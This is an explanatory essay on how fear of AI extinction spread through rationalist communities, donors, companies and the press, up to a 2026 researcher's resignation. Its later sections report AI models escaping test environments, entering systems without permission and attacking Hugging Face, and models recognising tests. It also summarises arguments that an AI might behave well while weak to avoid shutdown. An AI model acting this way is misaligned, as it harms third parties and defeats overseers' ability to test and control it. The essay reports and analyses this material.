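# How AI risk became a public concern: communities, funders and the press

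## What is to be explained, and five accounts of it

Around 2005, perhaps a few hundred people seriously worried that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control and wipe out humanity. In September 2026, this worry made news around the world after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted a warning on the social network X. The coverage included *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) in Singapore's The Straits Times, *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* in Turkey's Yeni Şafak, and *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* ("Now everyone knows him") in Austria's Kleine Zeitung.

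The rise of AI risk as a public concern involves several changes that could have happened separately. Journalists write far more about the danger than they did, and legislators and company heads now argue about it in public. Among the wider population, whether people believe that AI could end humanity is a separate question from how much it matters to them compared with wages, rents or war. A person can tell a pollster that extinction is possible and then not think about it again for a year. Researchers call an issue's rank among the things people care about its *salience*.

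### The dangers and the people who work on them

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes outcomes that people survive, such as a repressive world regime that AI surveillance made impossible to overthrow. Most arguments about AI and existential risk concern *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Designing AI systems is one such task, so a system good enough at it could help to build a better one, which could help to build a better one still. Engineers train AI systems on data rather than programming their behaviour line by line. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) that people already have very little ability to understand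 and control AIs' goals. If a system much more capable than its makers ended up with goals that conflicted with theirs, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Sceptics dispute most of the steps in this argument.

*Present-day harms* are those that AI systems already cause, such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children. The two categories overlap. If an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into another company's computers, it has done harm today, and people who fear extinction also treat the break-in as an early sign of lost control.

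The *AI safety community* consists of the researchers, institutes and campaigners who work mainly on severe or existential risks from advanced AI. The *AI ethics community* works mainly on discrimination, labour, surveillance and corporate power in existing AI. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, is one of its best-known figures. Two other groups come up constantly in arguments about who spread the concern. *Effective altruism* is a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and some of its donors became the main funders of AI safety. The *rationalists* are the community that grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where writers first developed many of the arguments about AI risk. These groups only partly overlap. Coxon, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, spent his young adulthood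 among London rationalists but was never a major figure among AI safety advocates.

### Four concepts from research on news and risk

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing an issue as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out in a text, so that the text favours a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what to do. Its main example is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme would "save 200" for certain and the other was a gamble with the same average result, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described that same option as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. A news story that frames AI as an extinction danger might give loss of control as the problem, a race between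 companies as the cause, recklessness as the fault and a treaty as the remedy, while a business story about the same companies would present a contest for customers. Entman also cautioned that readers have frames of their own and may not adopt the one in the text. Counting stories about extinction therefore shows how journalists framed AI, but not whether readers came to share that view.

*Agenda-setting* is the influence of press coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. Bernard Cohen, a scholar of the press and foreign policy, wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested the idea during the American presidential campaign of 1968 in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 undecided voters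 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and television networks that served the town. The outlets' emphasis on the main issues correlated with the voters' emphasis at 0.967, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

McCombs and Shaw cautioned that this did not prove the point, because they had compared the town as a whole with the press as a whole and had not matched individual voters with what they read. Events could also have driven both coverage and concern, since a war or a serious accident with an AI system can raise both without either causing the other. If weeks of headlines about runaway AI led more people to name AI as a leading national problem without changing their estimate of the danger, that would be agenda-setting. Later work, reviewed in *Agenda-Setting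 Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004), extended the idea from issues to their attributes, which brought it close to framing.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, the risk researchers Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why some hazards that experts rate as minor provoke very large public reactions. They pictured information about a risk as a signal that passes through "stations" such as the scientist who assesses it, public agencies, campaign groups, the news media, and friends and colleagues. Each station filters the signal, strengthens or weakens parts of it, attaches values to it and sends it on. The public reactions then have further effects, such as new rules or lost sales. One of their cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident brought stricter regulation, reduced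 the operation of reactors worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power. With AI, a researcher's guarded estimate might lose its conditions as it passes from a technical forum to a campaigner's post to a television caption.

Signals can also weaken along the way, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples include indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. The framework therefore applies both to the little attention AI risk received in 2005 and to the much greater attention it received in 2026. It does not establish whether either level was warranted, because its creators reject the distinction between a "true" risk and a socially distorted one. Critics have asked from the outset what the stations amplify, according to a commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre. There may be more coverage than the risk warrants, or the risk itself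 may have grown.

*Moral panic* does imply a verdict. The sociologist Stanley Cohen (not the Cohen cited above on the press) introduced the concept in 1972 for episodes in which the media present a group or condition, in stereotyped form, as a threat to society's values. Editors, politicians and accredited experts oppose it, and in time the alarm fades or leads to new laws. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, reports five features that a standard textbook uses to identify one: concern, hostility towards culprits, broad agreement, a reaction out of proportion to the threat, and a sudden rise that may end as suddenly. He adds a moral tone and a sense that the trouble is a symptom of a wider problem. In an AI version, the culprits might be laboratory executives and the wider problem an unaccountable technology industry.

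Disproportion is the hard part to establish, because calling a reaction excessive requires an independent measure of the threat, and there is no agreed measure for extinction by AI. "Nobody knows how to estimate it", the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC, in a remark repeated by the Los Angeles Times. Anyone who calls concern about AI a "moral panic" has therefore already taken a position on how dangerous AI is. Garland observes that the term has become a stock way to deflate other people's alarm in public debate.

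### Five accounts

According to the *evidence account*, which worried insiders give of themselves, informed people saw evidence and said so. Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. On this view, nobody had to promote the concern, because AI systems became more capable, some broke out of the environments in which companies were testing them, and the people closest to the work noticed first. One objection is that building a system and forecasting its effect on civilisation are different skills. Kleine Zeitung reported that Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning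 technician about climate change.

According to the *donor account*, a movement with money built the concern. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) approvingly quotes the physicist Andrew Côté, who holds that "nearly every single moral panic in recent years is a politically funded operation". Other critics, in the Hindustan Times article, see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot that some effective altruists promoted, and the label "Doomer Industrial Complex" implies the same charge. Côté's version covers so many panics that it is hard to test. It is easier to test the narrower claim that, without a small set of donors, most of the institutes, campaigns and articles that carried the argument would not have existed. That claim could be true even if everyone who was paid was sincere.

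The *company account* holds that the AI firms themselves are behind the alarm. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, argues that doomsday talk helps them exaggerate what their software can do, prepares the ground for laws that protect them from competition, distances executives from their own bad choices, and distracts the public from other abuses. This account can merge with the donor account, since the critics who see a plot think it would produce rules that favour the biggest companies. Coxon replies in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* that he had nothing to gain, because he left after four months, before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. That bears on his own motives, but much less on those of a company whose product sounds more powerful when people call it dangerous.

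In the *press account*, the news media magnified fears of AI, as they had with earlier technologies. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented AI coverage that follows the old rule "if it bleeds, it leads", playing up future extinction and diverting attention from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage. Bode adds that doomsday stories let outlets chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful. This fits older theory by Garland, who regards the mass media as typically both the prime movers of moral panics and their main beneficiaries, since an alarm sells papers and then generates further news. Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, reports Weiss-Blatt's findings in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, but reads the research differently. He thinks news outlets mostly follow the industry's lead and take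 its promises at face value. If he is right, the press may have inflated expectations of AI more than fear of it.

The *everyday account* holds that most people who are uneasy about AI expect it to take jobs, harm their children or raise their electricity bills, that they already distrusted technology companies, and that talk of extinction has added little. Bode's own list of valid concerns is similar and includes pollution, the resources AI consumes, and harm to workers and artists. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* gives Americans' existing criticism of the mass construction of data centres as one reason Coxon's warning found such an audience. This suggests that the two kinds of concern are hard to separate, since anger about a nearby data centre may make people readier to believe the worst about the AI it runs.

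Each account implies things that one could look for.

| Account | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Concern rises after new capabilities or incidents, first among those who see them at close hand, including people with nothing to gain | Equally well-informed people outside these circles stay unworried; concern follows publicity when the evidence has not changed |
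| Donor | Grants come before the institutes, campaigns and articles, and the leading voices depend on them | Concern comes first and money follows; it spreads just as far where the donors spent nothing |
| Company | Firms warn loudest when they seek investment or rules that rivals cannot meet | Firms play the danger down, fight the rules their warnings imply, or lose business by warning |
| Press | Coverage surges without a matching change in events and follows the course of past scares | Most coverage is promotional; concern grows as fast among people who see little news |
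| Everyday | People name jobs, children or bills when pollsters let them answer freely, and were uneasy before extinction made headlines | Unease jumps after extinction warnings and is strongest among those who find them convincing |

The evidence account and the company account conflict most directly over what insiders say in private. If the warnings are salesmanship, executives should sound more alarmed in public than among colleagues. Coxon reports the reverse. Yeni Şafak quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language for the press, and that he hears the same people express fear in private. One former employee's word cannot settle this, but internal documents or testimony under oath might.

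Elsewhere the accounts are compatible. A donor may fund an institute whose researchers believe what they publish. A company may repeat their warning because it makes the product sound powerful, and an editor may print it because stories about extinction draw readers. Someone who has heard of none of them may then agree with the warning because her electricity bill has gone up and she trusts nobody involved. None of this would show whether the fear is justified, since both paid advocates and sincere experts can be right or wrong. Each cause may also matter more at some stages than at others. Money could have had a large effect on who had time to write about superintelligence in 2010, but hardly any on what a schoolteacher thought of AI in 2026.

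## From essays and mailing lists to the first headlines, up to 2022

### Butler, Wiener and Good

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent the Christchurch newspaper The Press a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". He applied the theory of evolution to machines. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, so human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals, and Butler concluded that humanity was building its own successor. People would end up in the position of horses and dogs. He expected the machines to treat them well, since machines would depend on people for feeding, repair and reproduction, yet he ended by demanding the destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, because he also discusses courtship between steam engines. Butler reused the idea in his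 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Darwin took offence, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote for a more expert audience. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In 1949 The New York Times invited him to write about smart machines and asked for a second version, but never printed the essay. *The Machine Age* (1949) lay in MIT's archives until a scholar came across it in December 2012.

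A later warning did reach print when Wiener (1960) turned a lecture to a scientific meeting in Chicago into an article for *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener rejected the popular belief that machines must stay under human control because nothing can come out of them that people have not put in. He thought that checkers programs had already refuted this, since they could learn to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He warned that such machines work so fast that people may understand what one is doing only when it is too late to intervene. They also pursue the goal they have, whatever their owner had in mind. Wiener imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. He wrote that people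 had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The article already contains much of the present argument about AI systems with the wrong goals, and Wiener names Butler as a forerunner.

The scientists starting to build such machines belonged to a different camp. John McCarthy organised the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that launched the field, and a speaker in Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) says McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in reaction against Wiener.

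I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, argued that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" because it could design better machines. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good developed these ideas in talks to specialists in 1962 and 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, and published them in 1965 as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

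Good's paper was hardly a warning, since it opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. In another text, Good (1962) wanted there to be eventually only one, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Later writers presented him as warning of danger, sometimes carelessly. When the University of Cambridge quoted him in 2012 to introduce a new research centre, its press office said the paper had appeared in the magazine New Scientist rather than in a technical yearbook, changed "need ever make" to "will ever make", and dropped the condition about control.

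The paper's ideas probably reached most people indirectly, through *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on which Good advised Stanley Kubrick. Good, Butler and Wiener left no organisation behind, and public worry about automation in the 1960s was mostly about jobs. Their writings count against the claim that donors invented the fear of superintelligence, because the main arguments were in print decades before the donors appeared. They fit the narrower claim that such arguments make no progress until somebody has the time and money to work on them.

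### Mailing lists, blogs and an institute

The first organisation devoted to AI risk began as an effort to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer aged about 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He then came to think that advanced AI could be disastrous unless its designers first worked out how to give it suitable goals. By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, it was concentrating on the danger. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk that such an explosion ends in catastrophe.

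Yudkowsky had worked out his views in front of a small audience of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They argued on mailing lists such as Extropians, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson also took part, and later on SL4, which Yudkowsky set up. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The next year Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on the blog Overcoming Bias, which Bostrom's institute sponsored, and in 2009 Yudkowsky's part of it grew into the community site LessWrong. The founders of the institute and the blogs had been reading one another's messages for years, though to an outsider the two could look like separate sources of concern.

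Very little of this reached the wider public. From 2006 the Singularity Institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University. The San Francisco Chronicle treated the 2006 summit as a coming-out party for transhumanism. In 2011 the institute's offices were still four apartments in Berkeley. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

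### "Terminator centre" to open at Cambridge

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk grew out of a chance meeting between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the founding engineers of the internet phone service Skype. Price recalls their conversation in a Danish taxi in *My Route to Existential Risk*. He was about to take up a chair of philosophy at Cambridge, where he knew the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written a book on whether civilisation would survive the century. Price introduced Tallinn to Rees, and the three proposed a centre that would study biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI. LessWrong's readers heard of the plan in April 2012, but most newspapers covered it only in late November, after the university issued a long article.

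Price told the university's press office that people should think about gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their surroundings, not because humans hate them. He also wanted to win "academic respectability" for a subject that sounded like science fiction. The Associated Press's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) kept a similar tone, but other newsrooms did not. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre for practical ethics, lists six headlines, including "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University", and complains that they were invariably illustrated with red-eyed robot heads. Waibel's *Robot uprising risk to be studied* (2012) put a Terminator picture above a note that the centre would study biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change.

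One of Tallinn's remarks can be traced through nearly the whole chain. He told Price that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price repeated this to the press office, which printed it with the qualification. In one of the six headlines it became "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer". The headline presented an occasional feeling as fact, replaced the AI accident with robots, and applied to the reader what Tallinn had said about himself. This largely fits Kasperson and colleagues' description of social amplification.

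The Oxford blogger worried less that the pictures would frighten people than that they would make the subject look ridiculous. He argued that people dismiss silly-looking claims without considering them, and that a claim loses credibility if it resembles a silly one. Reporters choose the Terminator because everyone recognizes it as the image of automation gone wrong. Other outlets copy them, and later reporters learn from the copies what the subject is about. Researchers could avoid this by being boring and calling their work something like "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then neither the public nor grant-makers would care.

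### A book and two famous men

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2014, combined Good's argument with Wiener's. Bostrom argued that an extremely capable system could pursue almost any final goal, even a trivial one such as making paper clips. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve nearly any such goal. A system that understood this might behave well while it was weak and stop when it no longer needed to, so good conduct in tests would prove little. Bostrom called the problem of preventing this the "control problem" and argued that it had to be solved before the first superintelligence existed, since there might be no second attempt.

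The book was dense and came from an academic press, but Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, brought it a much larger audience. On 3 August he recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Users shared or liked the message thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. The book was not released in America until 1 September, according to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), so few users there could have checked his claim against it when he posted.

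Musk had written "AI", but the headline of Pasick (2014) used "robots" instead: *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* (2014) said that *Superintelligence* "involves a robot uprising", though the book's argument needs no robots. Musk had used similar imagery himself in June, when he told the business channel CNBC that there were films about this, "like Terminator", according to a compilation of Guardian reports at Manchester University. Bostrom was more careful. When someone at a conference asked him whether people should be scared of new technology, he said they should, "but scared about the right things", a remark repeated in Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014).

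Two offhand answers then became the most quoted lines of the period. On 24 October, answering questions at MIT, Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) kept the words "if I were to guess", which most later quotations lack. He also compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", a phrase used in the headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. In December a BBC interviewer asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about his new speech software, which used a simple form of AI. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

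The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quotes Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for a fairly long time. The article mentions job losses as the more immediate worry. The next day, AFP (2014) likened Hawking's scenario to the Terminator films.

Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, and neither offered new evidence. A critic whom ePanorama's *Stephen Hawking talking technology* quotes at length called them "the collective voice of AI panic" and their endlessly recycled remarks a goldmine for hurried reporters. Both also had links to people who had been making the argument for years. They sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that Tallinn had helped to found with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*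 (2015) lists both as advisers to the Cambridge centre. These links do not make them insincere, but Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and the Cambridge professors belonged to the same circle, so their warnings were not independent.

### The letter of January 2015

Tegmark's institute and the Cambridge centre brought this circle together with the people building AI at a conference. It took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and Tallinn paid for it, according to CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers kept the press out so that participants could speak candidly. Musk discussed the intelligence explosion on stage. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, found it remarkable that a man of Musk's stature was addressing a conference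 on AI ethics, "long the domain of obscure academics".

The participants' open letter was almost as bland as the Oxford blogger might have wanted. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories noted progress in speech recognition, image classification and self-driving vehicles, and hoped AI might help end disease and poverty. They recommended research on "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". A longer attached document covered self-driving cars, weapons, privacy and jobs, and only at the end discussed the possibility that people might lose control of a superintelligence.

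The letter was mildly worded because Tegmark wanted signatures both from those who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and from those, such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who felt that one-sided coverage was impugning their field. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed alongside Etzioni and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Because the wording suited both groups, we can infer little from a signature about what the signatory feared. Over 70 researchers had signed when the letter appeared on 11 January, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) counted more than 4,000 names a week later.

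Some newspapers reported the letter accurately. The Guardian's headline described experts as calling for research to avoid AI "pitfalls", although it singled out Musk. The BBC's headline, "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", was almost the opposite of the letter's request for more research. New Scientist announced an "open letter detailing AI danger", and The Independent named Hawking and Musk first. On the institute's own list of prominent signatories, Musk comes 37th and Hawking 46th, behind nearly all the best-known AI researchers. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who signed, said the letter was meant to inform the public without alarming it. The organisers do not seem to have minded the attention, since *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists 13 outlets that covered the letter.

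The timing of this first wave only partly supports the evidence account. AI had improved quickly since about 2012, and the signatories gave that as their reason for writing. But no accident had occurred, and no system of 2014 could do anything like what Bostrom described. The change in those months was that Bostrom's book came out and two celebrities talked about it.

### Less news, more researchers

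The wave of coverage subsided within a year or two, probably in part because there was little new to report. The letter's signatories had asked for research, which produced technical papers, and reporters kept using the old quotations. Around 2018, a Washington Post article republished in the NZ Herald still introduced the subject with Musk's remark about a demon, Hawking's warning, and Bill Gates's comment that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

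Meanwhile, the work moved into the companies. Ilya Sutskever had signed the letter as a Google researcher, and in December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, whose backers included Musk. Two graduate students who had also signed, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with researchers from Google and OpenAI. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. Christiano later led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. People outside the industry had little reason to notice this, because it concerned training methods and jobs in a few laboratories.

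The university institutes also turned to officials and companies. In 2018 the Oxford and Cambridge centres published a joint report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI, which recommended more caution in publishing some results. The next year OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* presents that decision as a result of the report. The university wrote this account for a national assessment that rewards influence outside academia, so it had an incentive to claim credit, though the account names an official of an industry coalition as a supporting witness. It also describes more than 35 expert workshops, evidence given to the European Commission, and a parliamentary group on future generations that the Cambridge researchers helped to create. None of this was front-page news, but it meant that more civil servants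 and legislators had encountered the idea of AI risk before the next wave of coverage.

The AI stories that did cause alarm in these years were mostly about present-day harms. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica examined software that courts used to predict reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The New York Times revealed in 2020 that a small company, Clearview AI, had gathered billions of photographs from the web to help police identify strangers. Later that year Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said the company had fired her. The dispute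 made the AI ethics community much better known.

Forecasts of job losses appeared throughout the period. One of the most quoted, from 2013, put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, and its co-author Michael Osborne also signed the 2015 letter. The document attached to that letter covered both privacy and jobs, but most headline writers passed over them. Reporters could investigate these harms by interviewing defendants and testing programs, which they could not do with superintelligence. A few prominent stories cannot show how far the balance of coverage shifted. Measuring that would take a count across whole years of news.

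### What readers made of it

Documents of this kind are strong evidence of who wrote something first, in what words, and whom they already knew, but weak evidence of what readers thought. Thousands of people shared Musk's tweet, but some may have been mocking it. Several thousand signed the 2015 letter, but people who sign a letter usually agree with it before they read it.

The effect of the Terminator pictures is the hardest to judge. The Oxford blogger thought they led readers to dismiss AI risk as silly, while critics of "AI panic" believed that coverage in the same style was frightening people. Both could be right about different readers, and we can't tell from the headlines alone how readers reacted.

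## Open letters, books and a resignation, 2023 to 2026

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild letter of 2015, published a much blunter one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. The letter discussed losing control of civilisation, as well as propaganda and the automation of jobs.

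More than 1,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, had signed the letter when reporters began covering it. Reuters and The New York Times put Elon Musk in their headlines, as newspapers had in 2015. Anyone could sign online, and the early list included prank signatures, such as one for China's president, Xi Jinping. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, whose paper on language models the letter cited, objected that its signatories focused on imagined future minds and ignored the companies already exploiting workers and concentrating power. No leading laboratory adopted the pause that the letter called for.

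Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME that week, he predicted that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A Fox News correspondent read out the prediction at a White House briefing the next day, and people in the room laughed.

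No one organised Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, which The New York Times reported on 1 May 2023. He told the paper that he had once thought AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. The same day, Hinton complained that the article implied he had left to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. He was 75 and one of the most eminent computer scientists in the world, so his warning supported the evidence account much better than Musk's or Stephen Hawking's had.

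On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic: Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The statement included no remedy, so people who disagreed about pauses and laws could all sign it. It was also hard to misreport. The BBC summarised it fairly in the headline "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn".

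### From Bletchley to Paris

On 1 and 2 November 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and I. J. Good had broken codes. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models. In an open letter, more than 100 campaigners, trade unionists and researchers called the summit a missed opportunity because it left out the workers and communities that AI was already affecting. Much of the coverage on the last day focused on Sunak's interview of Musk, who predicted that eventually nobody would need a job.

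Official language changed early in 2025. President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In February, at the Paris summit that succeeded Bletchley, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

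Outside government, the warnings became longer and more detailed. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about an imaginary company whose systems take over its AI research. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and the AI kills humanity in 2030. In the other, people slow down and keep control. The New York Times covered the story on publication, and in May Vance told one of the paper's columnists that he had read *AI 2027*.

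Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. They argue that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them and cannot choose what goals the systems end up with, and they repeat Bostrom's point that there may be no second attempt. They ask for an international treaty to stop the work. The book became a bestseller, although the New York Times's reviewer found it exasperating.

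In October the Future of Life Institute released a poll and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The Guardian's headline began with "Harry and Meghan". The signatures show that concern about AI risk had spread well beyond the circle of 2015.

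A documentary, *The AI Doc*, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. In it, co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, interviews people who expect AI to bring catastrophe, people who expect it to bring abundance, and the heads of the leading AI laboratories.

In April somebody attacked Altman's home in San Francisco, and an OpenAI executive blamed "doomer" rhetoric, using the common nickname for people who fear the worst from AI. Two weeks earlier, an X account called "John Doomer" had answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes how the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the industry watchdog Tyler Johnston connected the account to Build American AI, a pro-industry group that also paid influencers. A violent post from a supposed doomer is therefore poor evidence of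 what people worried about AI were telling one another. We don't know from this what the attacker had read.

### Seven posts on a Tuesday evening

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken out of test environments or got into real computer systems without permission. In one case OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

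Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, published his seven posts on the evening of 8 September. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes nearly all of the text. He wrote that he had resigned from Anthropic that day after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected that AI systems could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power. The third post contained the line about AI killing us all by the end of the decade.

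In the rest of the thread, Coxon discussed why such people carry on. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not launch. Yet he was hopeful about cooperation, because he thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories more likely. He added that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking other researchers whether they wanted to keep their heads down. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but had not called it fake.

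Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge quantities of text, images and code, rather than on safety. He did not bring any documents. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared what it would do under more pressure. He also said it was "just a daily fact" of the work that models recognise when someone is testing them. He rejects the word whistleblower, which both his admirers and his critics use, because he thinks he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

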